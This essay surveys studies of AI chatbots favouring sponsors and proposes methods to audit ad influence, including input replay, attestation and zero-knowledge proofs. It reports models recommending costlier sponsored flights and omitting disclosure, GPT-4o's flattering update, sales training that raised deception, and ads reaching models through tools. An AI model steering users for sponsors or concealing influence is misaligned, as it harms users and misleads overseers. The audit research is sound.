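*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking website. In the April version, the model's standing instructions were to give priority to flights from three sponsoring airlines. A customer then wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model could choose between two flights with similar schedules. The sponsor's flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other cost between $500 and $699. At these prices, the sponsored flight cost more than twice as much on average, although the abstract describes it as almost twice as expensive.

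The models differed widely in how often they recommended the expensive sponsored flight, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. When the customer's profile suggested little money, such as a job in fast food, Gemini 3 Pro never recommended it, Claude 4.5 Opus did so 27% of the time, and the other 21 models each did so at least 30% of the time. Models generally recommended it more often to wealthier customers. Letting a model reason before it answered widened this gap, lowering the rate by 9 percentage points on average for poorer customers and raising it by 17.5 for wealthier ones.

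The rich and poor customers in the comparison differed in more than money. The wealthier customers were flying to a concert or a holiday, while the poorer ones had a family emergency or a problem with a landlord, and a model might reasonably treat those trips differently. The paper also reports no trials without a sponsor, so we can't tell how often each model would have picked the expensive flight anyway. It would presumably almost never do so for a fast-food worker, but it may do so more often for a neurosurgeon. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University found that Claude Opus 4.8 suggested flights costing $198 more on average to users whose profiles indicated wealth than to those whose profiles indicated a low income.

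Suppose a model recommends an expensive flight to 60% of wealthy customers and 45% of poor ones when the airline is a sponsor, and to 20% and 5% when it isn't. Sponsorship raises the rate by 40 points in both groups, so it doesn't explain the 15-point gap between them. Without the sponsor-free trials, a reader would probably conclude that the model favors sponsors more when the customer is wealthy.

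Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models took account of the money involved. They told each model how much the customer had and what commission the website would earn, and modelled the chance of a sponsored recommendation as

P(sponsored) = σ(*α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ).

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, *w* is the customer's wealth, *r* is the commission rate, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A high *β* means the model responds to the extra cost relative to the customer's wealth. For a $1,350 sponsored flight and a $600 unsponsored one, the fraction is −0.15 for somebody with $5,000 and about −0.004 for somebody with $200,000. A high *γ* means the model responds to the website's income, and *α* is its tendency to recommend the sponsor regardless of either. Most models responded to the customer's wealth,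 but their response to the commission was less consistent.

In another variation, the researchers added a line telling the model to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models then recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every condition, often more than 90% of the time. An auditor should therefore give a company little credit for a standing instruction to put users first until someone has measured how it affects the model's recommendations.

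Some customers had already chosen the cheaper flight and only wanted the model to book it. GPT-5.1 still mentioned the sponsored flight in about 94% of its replies when it reasoned first, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in any model's replies, so fact-checking would not have flagged any of them. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus left it out at least 95% of the time, even though it almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably than the customer's choice.

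A model's result on one task was a poor guide to its result on another. When students asked for help with a maths problem, GPT-5.1 never advertised a sponsor's study service, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 39% of its replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. In another test, the sponsors were payday lenders and people who were short of money asked for advice. The instructions were to promote the lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders at most 1% of the time, and every other model in that test suggested them at least 60% of the time.

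### Repeating the experiment

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on ten models whose weights anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53.0%. Wu and colleagues' main finding therefore holds for models they had not tested.

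The replication is just as useful for the errors it reports. Both teams used a language model as a judge to classify the replies, and Maier and colleagues at first got badly wrong results without any visible error. They had set one judge's output limit too low, so it used the whole limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software then recorded a sponsored rate of 4.7%, where they had expected about 65%. Some models' replies arrived in a different part of the output, so the software stored them as blank. The judge also read the models' private reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" there, and recorded that the customer had been told.

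All three mistakes made the models look less influenced, or more open about the influence, than they were. A company that checked its own assistant with faulty software could report a clean result in good faith. Auditors can guard against this by first running the software on replies they know favour a sponsor.

Even with these faults fixed, the choice of judge mattered. On the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o counted 47% as sponsored recommendations, another model 65% and a third 71%. Testers should use one judge throughout a comparison and have people read a large enough sample of the replies. Maier and colleagues counted promotions of payday lenders by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also catch a warning against them. After reading 30 replies, they put the resulting overcount below 2%, but even if all 30 had been counted correctly, the error rate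 could still be nearly 10%.

They also report that their *α* for GPT-3.5, 0.81, closely matches the original 0.86. This is doubtful because the two figures are probably on different scales. Theirs is in log-odds and converts to a probability of 69%. Wu and colleagues describe their values as base recommendation rates and report none above 1.00, so 0.86 probably means 86%. The finding that GPT-3.5 responds to a customer's wealth is better supported. It recommended the sponsored flight 10% to 15% of the time to customers with $500 and about 90% of the time to those with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed these rates by only a few percentage points.

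Maier and colleagues then added a request of at most 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
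| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but the request that worked best also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone removed most of the effect. Nobody tested a table without that instruction. The request is still useful to travellers who want a cheap flight. But a question with a clear criterion, such as the lowest price, leaves a sponsor little to influence, so auditors should mostly ask questions that give the model some discretion, such as which hotel would suit a family.

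### Advertisements for drugs

Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues studied how models respond when a drug ad is in their input, which is very different from an operator instructing them to favour sponsors. Their study, *Ad-verse Effects*, appeared in The Lancet Digital Health on November 11, 2026. Shryock (2026) explains in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each model received the case either alone or with a real, clearly labelled drug ad immediately before it. The patient and the possible treatments stayed the same.

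The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the ad and 35% without it. Because the study included trials without an ad, the difference of about 12.6 percentage points measures the ad's influence, unlike the flight experiment's rates. The study covered 258,559 responses, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French-language account of the study, adds that the ad described the drug without asking the model to recommend it. The effect exceeded 20 points for all three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four model-case pairs, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. For two models this happened with dapagliflozin, a heart failure drug.

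The ads mostly shifted the choice between drugs that were all appropriate for the patient, and did not clearly increase recommendations of poor treatments or unproven supplements. A study of mutual funds in personal finance magazines found something similar, since the funds that advertising helped did about as well as the others. A doctor who reviewed each answer for medical soundness would have missed the influence. The models' written reasons mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of responses, though responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% in the other responses.

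Comparing an ad with no ad cannot show whether the models responded to the advertising or would have responded the same way to any paragraph about the drug. A tester could find out by adding trials that present the same facts as an extract from a reference book. If both texts had the same effect, labelling the ad more clearly would probably not help, and the company would have to keep the ad out of the input. The study also covered only single questions, with models from February 2026, and did not examine whether the answers changed what anyone prescribed.

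### Whether people notice

Users probably don't reliably notice a sponsor's influence, so companies have less to lose from it and auditors can't rely on complaints. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes a chatbot built to weave ads into its replies. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, might get a suggestion to count calories with a particular app. According to the version AIhub (2026) published, 179 people did everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one with hidden ads or one with labelled ads, without knowing that the experiment was about advertising. Many participants said that the chatbot had affected their decisions.

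Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured people's choices by having 2,012 regular e-book readers pick one book to keep from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so without any influence about 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book. In the table, the detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

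| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

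Moving sponsored books to the front had little effect, while the chatbot's persuasion nearly tripled their share. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but sponsored books still got twice the share expected by chance, and only 14.6% of participants in that group reported any bias. The five models did not differ significantly, unlike those in the flight experiment. This may be because Salvi and colleagues explicitly told the models to persuade, whereas Wu and colleagues left theirs more room to put the customer first.

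The labels lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so the true reduction could be as large as 12 points or zero.

Participants were also content with what they got. Those who had used a chatbot rated the experience more highly than those who had used the search page, and when offered a dollar in place of the book, persuaded participants kept the book about as often as the others. Even after learning which books were sponsored, only about 5% of the persuaded participants switched from the book to the money. Trust metrics like those OpenAI reported in March would probably not have detected this influence.

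### Software that looks for ads

Software can check far more answers than people can. Most detectors of generated ads are classifiers, which learn what wording tends to indicate an ad from examples with and without ads. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on a public collection of 30,731 answers from four AI search services, including Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. The researchers who built it had language models insert an ad into copies of 13,996 of those answers. They used artificial ads because they knew of no public collection of real ones.

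An advertiser can try to avoid detection by changing the style of its ads. Heineking and colleagues sorted styles by whether an ad is overt or covert and whether it appeals to reason or emotion. An overt ad might praise a phone's battery at length, while a covert one might list the phone as one option among several. The researchers generated new ads in these styles, some with different language models, and ran the detectors again. Detectors that mark the exact words of an ad remained largely reliable, but simpler ones, small enough to run on a user's device, did much worse on the new styles.

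An ad blocker would need those small detectors, but an auditor can use the larger ones. Even the larger ones are limited by their training data, which consisted of ads added to finished answers. If a model recommends one suitable drug instead of another, or leaves out a cheaper rival, there may be no added passage to find. A detector also cannot distinguish a paid recommendation from an enthusiastic unpaid one.

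False alarms are also a problem when ads are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a hidden ad, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of clean answers. Among 100,000 answers, it would catch 95 of the 100 ads and flag 999 clean answers, so fewer than one in ten flagged answers would contain an ad. Auditors can use such a detector to choose answers for closer study, but a flagged answer is not evidence of a breach.

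### Ads that reach the model

These experiments show how a model or its users respond when researchers introduce a sponsor. They do not show that any company exposes its assistant to one, and the rates they report apply to particular versions of models, which companies replace often. But they give good reason to think that if the model behind ChatGPT could see ads, some answers would change in ways that few users would notice. OpenAI's statement that the chat model cannot see the ads therefore needs to be verified by inspecting what the live system passes to the model. Even if the statement is true, the model could have acquired a preference for sponsors in training.

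Ads can also reach an assistant from outside OpenAI's ad system, through tools such as shopping searches, because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's input. Assistants call many of these tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, examined 101,363 openly accessible servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). When they queried the servers, 226 returned ads. Only 9.3% of those ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and about 65% of the links hid where they led.

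In many cases the tool's operator had inserted the ads, so an AI company could truthfully say that its own ads never reach the model, even though other people's ads do. Such ads appear to be rare, though the researchers could not examine servers that require a login. Testers could give a model these real ads instead of writing sponsors' messages themselves.

ChatGPT's "Ask ChatGPT" menu item passes an ad to the model at the user's request. The input is then much like that in the drug study, with a labelled ad followed by a question. A mattress ad shared this way might also affect the answer to a later, more general question, such as which mattress is best for back pain.

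Outsiders can test this without OpenAI's help. Each time an ad appears, the tester tosses a coin and either shares the ad or types a message expressing interest in the same product. Either way, the tester then asks the same general question. The test needs the typed message as a comparison because an assistant may reasonably return to a product its user has shown interest in. If the brand comes up more often after the tester shares the ad, the advertiser's text has influenced an answer that was no longer about the ad.

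## How to check that the ad system cannot reach the answer

An inspector with access to the live system can check directly whether anything commercial enters the model's input, which outsiders can only infer. OpenAI claims that ads run on separate systems and that the model cannot see them by default, and both claims are precise enough to inspect. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI executive Asad Awan also made the second claim on the company's podcast. An inspection can also test the wider claim that no commercial interest affects which pages, products and tools the assistant consults. Like a comparison of accounts, it can't detect a preference that the model learned in training, or standing instructions that someone chose because they brought in more money.

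### From the request to the answer

The inspector begins by drawing the path that the data takes:

request → account settings → choice of model → instructions and memory → search and tools → model → final edits → answer → ad system

ChatGPT's ad system reads the conversation, so some data has to flow from the answer to the ads. The inspector is looking for a path that could carry data from the ads to the answer. The table shows where that data could enter.

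| Step | How a commercial input could enter | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Account settings | Software treats people who can get ads differently, beyond the published limits on ad-free accounts | Every rule that reads a user's ad status |
| Model routing (choosing which model answers) | Questions that attract expensive ads go to a different model | Everything the routing software takes into account |
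| Standing instructions | A template inserts a sponsor's name | All versions of the text and the code that fills in the blanks |
| Memory | A topic list made for ad targeting returns as a saved preference | Which programs can write to memory |
| Search and product ranking | Bids, commissions or ad clicks count as ranking factors | The origin of each factor |
| Tool choice | The list of tools puts a partner first or omits its rival | The list and the rule that orders it |
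| Generation | Software makes a brand's name more probable as the model writes | The settings that control word choice |
| Final edits | A later program adds a link, product card or suggested question | All code between the model and the screen |

Memory is worth checking early because the assistant and the ad system both use it. OpenAI tells users that, with memory on, ChatGPT "may save and use memories" when selecting an ad. That may just be loose wording, but if selecting an ad can create a memory, later answers could draw on that memory. The "Ask ChatGPT" menu item is a permitted path from an ad to the model, and the inspector should confirm that this path opens only when a user selects the item.

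### Code, permissions and change logs

The engineers' diagram shows how they believe the system works, so the inspector has to check it against the code. The inspector traces every item in the model's input to its source. This is slower than searching the code for words like "advertiser" but more reliable, since a ranking factor named "merchant quality" might include whether the merchant pays a commission. The inspector also checks configuration files as carefully as the code, because a rule favouring one hotel chain could be a single line in a settings file that staff can edit without touching the program.

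Copied data is particularly easy to miss. If a nightly job copies a list of advertisers into the search index, the search software can read that list without connecting to the ad system, so the two will look separate.

Next, the inspector checks which programs and employees can read ad data, and which can change anything used to produce the answer. There should be a good reason for any program or employee to have both kinds of access. Even if the ad system runs on separate services, as EconoTimes reported, those services can still share a database with the assistant. The inspector should also test the access restrictions, for example by trying to write to the memory store with the ad system's credentials, which should fail.

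These checks show the system only as it is on one day. To cover the period since ads began in February 2026, the inspector needs the log of every change to the code, settings and permissions. The inspector should look closely at changes made shortly before the inspection, emergency changes that skipped the usual review, and temporary permissions that nobody withdrew. Software usually writes such logs automatically, so they are good evidence, like the printer's schedule in the Staples Center affair.

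### Replaying requests with the ad system off

A large assistant has too much code for anyone to be sure they understand all of it, so the inspector should also run an experiment. The company first gives the inspector a fingerprint of its complete request log, so that it cannot alter the log later without being detected. The inspector then picks 10,000 requests at random. Engineers use a copy of the system to rebuild the model's full input for each request twice, once with the ad system on and once with it off.

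A program reduces each input to a hash, a short code that changes if even one letter of the input changes. If two hashes match, the inputs were, for practical purposes, identical, so the inspector can compare inputs without reading anybody's conversations. The hash must cover everything that could affect the answer, including images, the list of tools, the model's version and any adjustment to word probabilities.

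When the engineers rebuild the input with the ad system running, its hash should match the one the live service recorded at the time. If it doesn't, either the copy differs from the real system or something such as the clock has changed and needs to be reset. The engineers also have to run the search again, using the recorded query on a saved copy of the index. If they reused the recorded results, the two inputs would match even if payments had determined the ranking.

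Switching off the ad system leaves any copied advertiser lists in place, so the engineers should remove those too. A third run with scrambled bids is worth adding, because noninterference requires the input to stay the same whatever advertisers bid. Before trusting a clean result, the inspector should plant a fault to confirm that the test detects it. For example, an engineer can add a rule that inserts one extra word when an invented advertiser bids, which should make the hashes differ.

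Suppose none of the 10,000 pairs differs. If a share *p* of all requests would differ, the chance of picking 10,000 that don't is

(1 − *p*)^10,000.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so the inspector can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. (Dividing three by the number of requests gives approximately the same limit.) For a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.03% would still come to 360,000 messages a week if each user sent just one.

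#### A rule for one advertiser

A secret arrangement with one small hotel might affect one request in ten million. A random sample of 10,000 requests would have a 0.1% chance of including an affected request, and a sample of three million would have about a 26% chance.

The inspector can do much better by sampling separately for each advertiser. The ad system's records list the candidate ads for each conversation, so the inspector can pick 30 requests for which the hotel's ad was a candidate. If the secret rule affects a tenth of such requests, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Doing this for all of OpenAI's 100,000 or so advertisers also takes three million replays, but it properly tests every advertiser. The amount of computation is manageable because the model does not have to write any answers.

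The inspector can safely choose requests by advertiser here, unlike in the Hilton example, because they are comparing answers to the same request. The sample should also include some requests about the hotel's competitors, since a rule could favor the hotel by demoting them. If the logs contain too few suitable requests, the inspector can write more.

If one of 100,000 advertisers has a secret deal, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including it. An inspector who can't test every advertiser should start with the largest ones and those with unusual contracts.

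### Why identical requests get different answers

Even if every input matches, software could still alter the answer while the model writes it or afterwards. To rule this out, the inspector has to compare answers. These vary because the software makes random choices of words, but engineers can repeat those choices by reusing the seed, the number the software uses to generate them.

The rest of the variation comes from rounding. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which chips add numbers. A computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Such differences rarely matter, but when two words are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one the model chooses. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and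 colleagues, 2026) explains that one changed word is usually enough to change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable word, and produced 80 different answers.

Engineers can make the answers repeatable by fixing the order of addition regardless of batch size. When Gond and colleagues tried this, the server's output fell by 56%, even though only one of the 11 requests it was handling needed a repeatable answer. Their own method rechecks only the requests that need it. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead pad the batches to a fixed size while the model writes, which gave 15% to 324% more output than fixing the order.

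Speed matters little for an audit of 10,000 requests. A bigger difficulty is that CoRun guarantees the same answer only if the hardware, the software and the way the model is divided among the chips are all the same. A company that serves users from several kinds of machine would need a matching test system for each.

#### Checking answers without exact repetition

Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates rounding differences. The company records the seed for every answer. The inspector gives the question and the answer to a trusted copy of the model and works out, for each token, what the copy would have chosen with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens matched in the researchers' tests. When a token doesn't match, a score measures how far the copy was from choosing the company's token. Rounding mostly produces small gaps, so a large one is suspicious.

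Given 300 tokens of output, the method reliably detected a model compressed to four-bit numbers. The tests covered compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, and a sponsor's influence could be harder to find than these. A rule that occasionally boosts one hotel's name would change very few tokens, and averaging over thousands of tokens would hide the change. The inspector should therefore also look at the largest individual gaps.

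If the company did not record the seeds, the inspector can compare whole collections of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy for this. Let *k* be a measure of how similar two answers are, such as the number of positions at which they have the same token. The squared discrepancy between collections X and Y is

average *k* within X + average *k* within Y − 2 × average *k* between X and Y.

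If two answers from the same collection agree at 12 positions on average, and answers from different collections agree at nine, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether a result of six could be chance, the inspector pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times and recalculates each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give six or more, the collections probably came from different systems.

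*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, which is the standard false alarm rate. An inspector should therefore treat a pass as weak evidence. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, so the inspector should run both collections on the same software.

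Distribution tests suit tool choice better because there are only a few outcomes to count. *AgentProv* (2026) gives a model standard tasks and compares how often it selects each tool with how often a reference model does. An inspector could run the same test with the ad system on and off to see whether the assistant selects Expedia more often when Expedia is advertising.

### Showing that users get the inspected system

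A company could pass an inspection and change its software the following week. Even an honest company can lose track of what its servers are doing. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

Secure hardware can provide a continuing check. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. In a process called remote attestation, the chip hashes software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. If the hash matches that of the software the inspector reviewed, the machine is running the reviewed software.

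Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the best-known use of this idea for AI, a system that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple lists the hash of every production version of the software in a public log that it cannot secretly edit, and publishes the software for researchers to examine. The phone encrypts each request so that only machines running listed software can read it. Apple's staff cannot log in to those machines and change what they do.

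Apple also prevents its system from steering particular users to particular machines. Requests carry no information that identifies the sender, and another company's relay hides the phone's internet address. Apple does this for privacy, but a similar design would stop an AI company from sending inspectors to unbiased servers and everyone else to servers that favour sponsors.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would extend to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA chips. For the components that could do the most damage, the hardware evidence must come from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

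These checks show which program is running, but someone still has to read the program to find out whether it favours sponsors. Apple also pays for an outside audit of how it sets up and protects the machines, but the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services that run on them. ChatGPT would be harder to protect this way because it relies on saved memories, web searches and outside tools, whereas Apple's Private Cloud Compute keeps nothing after a request. If OpenAI ran only the model in secure hardware, payments could still influence the search results that reach it, so the ranking software would have to run in secure hardware too.

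*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), goes further by tying each answer to an audit result. The auditor loads the test and the company loads the model into secure hardware, which runs the test and signs a record containing the result and hashes of the test and model. Each answer a user later receives comes with a signed record linking it to the question, the model and the audit result. An auditor could test for sponsor bias this way without seeing the model's weights.

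Their prototype ran a small, compressed Llama model on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics chip's 12 cents. (The abstract's figure of 21.7 times leaves out the extra cost of the secure hardware.)

Graphics chips with built-in protection have since greatly reduced the slowdown from secure hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

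Whether the chip's evidence can be trusted depends on who has physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a small device between a computer's memory and its socket. On some Intel processors, an attacker can then extract the signing key and forge the evidence. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic and proposes certificates that show which organisation manages a machine. These certificates help if users trust that organisation, but not if it is the company under inspection, so someone else should have custody of the machines.

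### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusting the chip's manufacturer. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that commits it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each answer, the company supplies a proof that the model with those weights produced that output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds, and forging one should be practically impossible.

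Producing the proofs takes most of the computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that one system takes over 13 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Another proves 86 tokens a minute for a model with only 270 million parameters, and it needed 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory when Xia and colleagues ran it on a 1,024-token prompt. The proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers or fixed decimals, so the company would have to serve that version to its users.

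Much faster methods are appearing. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, which would be fast enough for a live chat. But according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable had not disclosed its proof system as of August 12, 2026, so an auditor could not assess how hard its proofs would be to forge.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the work for a seven-billion-parameter model from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds by having the user check only the calculations along a path through the network. The proofs are about nine times larger, and their security depends on the weaker assumption that different models' internal values can be told apart. That may not be true of two models that differ only in how they treat one sponsor.

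A company could also save work by committing to all its answers and then proving only those an auditor picks at random. If 1% of the answers came from a different model, 300 proofs would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. At 13 minutes each, the proofs would take about 65 hours on one chip. But they don't check the model's input, so an answer based on search results that a sponsor had paid to reorder would still pass.

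## How to check that revenue does not shape later training

OpenAI says ChatGPT's answers "are optimized based on what's most helpful to you" (Fortune, *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). A company can't measure helpfulness directly, so it trains its models on substitutes such as ratings, and some of these are closely tied to revenue. A commercial preference learned this way becomes part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so comparing accounts or inspecting the live service won't reveal it.

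Companies usually turn ratings into training in two steps. People or models first compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the company trains a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard method, scores of *r*_A and *r*_B mean that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Any feature that raises an answer's score, for good or bad reasons, becomes more common.

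### How revenue could enter

Revenue would shape training most directly if the company counted an ad click or a purchase as a sign of a good answer. Suppose a user's dishwasher smells. One answer explains how to clean the filter, and another compares new dishwashers. If purchases raise an answer's score, the comparison will tend to score higher, even if nobody at the company names a sponsor. The next model will then suggest buying things more often, even to people who never see an ad.

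A company could keep all ad data out of training and still get much the same result by training on a proxy, a measure that rises and falls with revenue. People who come back every day see more ads, so training a model to bring them back also trains it to earn more. OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether that covers the number of visits. Proxies are hard to judge because people also return to an assistant when it is helpful.

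Revenue can shape a model without affecting any training signal if it affects which version the company releases. Suppose a company trains five versions that differ by chance in how often they recommend a purchase, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the highest of the five will be about 1.16 points above the mean. If the company releases that version because it earns the most, the recommendation rate rises by that amount. If the company then trains five new versions from the released version each time, ten releases would raise the rate by nearly 12 points, even though the training data was neutral throughout.

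Revenue could also shape training through licensed text. Training on a retailer's catalogue teaches a model more about that retailer's products, and a contract could require the AI company to use the catalogue. The "Ask ChatGPT" menu item is a smaller route. It puts an advertiser's text into a conversation, so the ad becomes training data if OpenAI trains on such conversations.

### What ratings and sales have done to models

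OpenAI has had trouble with a training signal before, though not one connected to advertising. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said in May that it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI had released the update after good results in automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users, even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off.

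The episode matters for an auditor because nobody intended the result. Collecting ratings is sensible, and nobody would have been alarmed to see them listed in an inventory as "user feedback". OpenAI also learned of the problem largely because flattery is easy to notice. Users would probably have complained less if the model had become slightly more likely to recommend products.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model is trained to make sales. Two small open models, Llama and Qwen, wrote pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers who chose between two pitches for each product, and the researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a variation, they also trained it to predict the customers' reasons. GPT-4o then checked pitches for new products against the product descriptions.

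After training on the winning pitches alone, Llama beat its original version in 56.3% of comparisons, and the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. When training also included the customers' reasons, Llama won 55.9% of comparisons, and the share rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales from the first method with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the second. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

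The rise to 2.60% would be only about three extra pitches among the 1,024 test products, which could easily be chance. Qwen's sales hardly improved, though its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%. The evidence from social media is stronger. When El and Zou trained Qwen on the news posts that simulated users preferred, it won 57.5% of comparisons, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training.

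Rewarding a model for winning over an audience can therefore make it less truthful, even when it is told to stay truthful. But the effect varies so much between models that an auditor has to measure it for each one. El and Zou's models were also much smaller than ChatGPT's, and they wrote pitches rather than advising users.

### An inventory of training signals

The auditor should first request a list of everything that has changed the model since a stated date, with the source of each item. The list should include text, ratings, reward models, automatic scores and the tests used to decide which version to release. The table gives example entries.

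| Item | How revenue could affect it | What the auditor should examine |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The company gives more weight to ratings from users who see ads | How it samples and weights ratings |
| A "successful conversation" score | The formula counts a purchase as success | The formula and the origin of every number in it |
| Return visits | Users who return see more ads | Who proposed the measure and why; how closely it tracks ad revenue |
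| A partner's articles or catalogue | The contract requires the company to train on them | The contract, and how often the model trains on the text |
| Text or ratings from another model | That model already favours sponsors | The same list for that model |

To look for proxies for revenue, the auditor can calculate how closely each score tracks ad revenue across a large sample of conversations. A close match is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove influence, because a good answer about running shoes may lead to both a high rating and a purchase. Comparing conversations on the same subject makes the test fairer. If answers about smelly dishwashers consistently score higher when the user goes on to buy a new dishwasher, the company should have to explain why.

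A list that the company writes for the auditor is only as good as the company's memory and honesty. Records made during training are better, provided that nobody can quietly change them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that makes changes visible. Each entry gets a hash that depends on both its contents and the hash before it:

*h*ₜ = hash(*h*ₜ₋₁, entryₜ).

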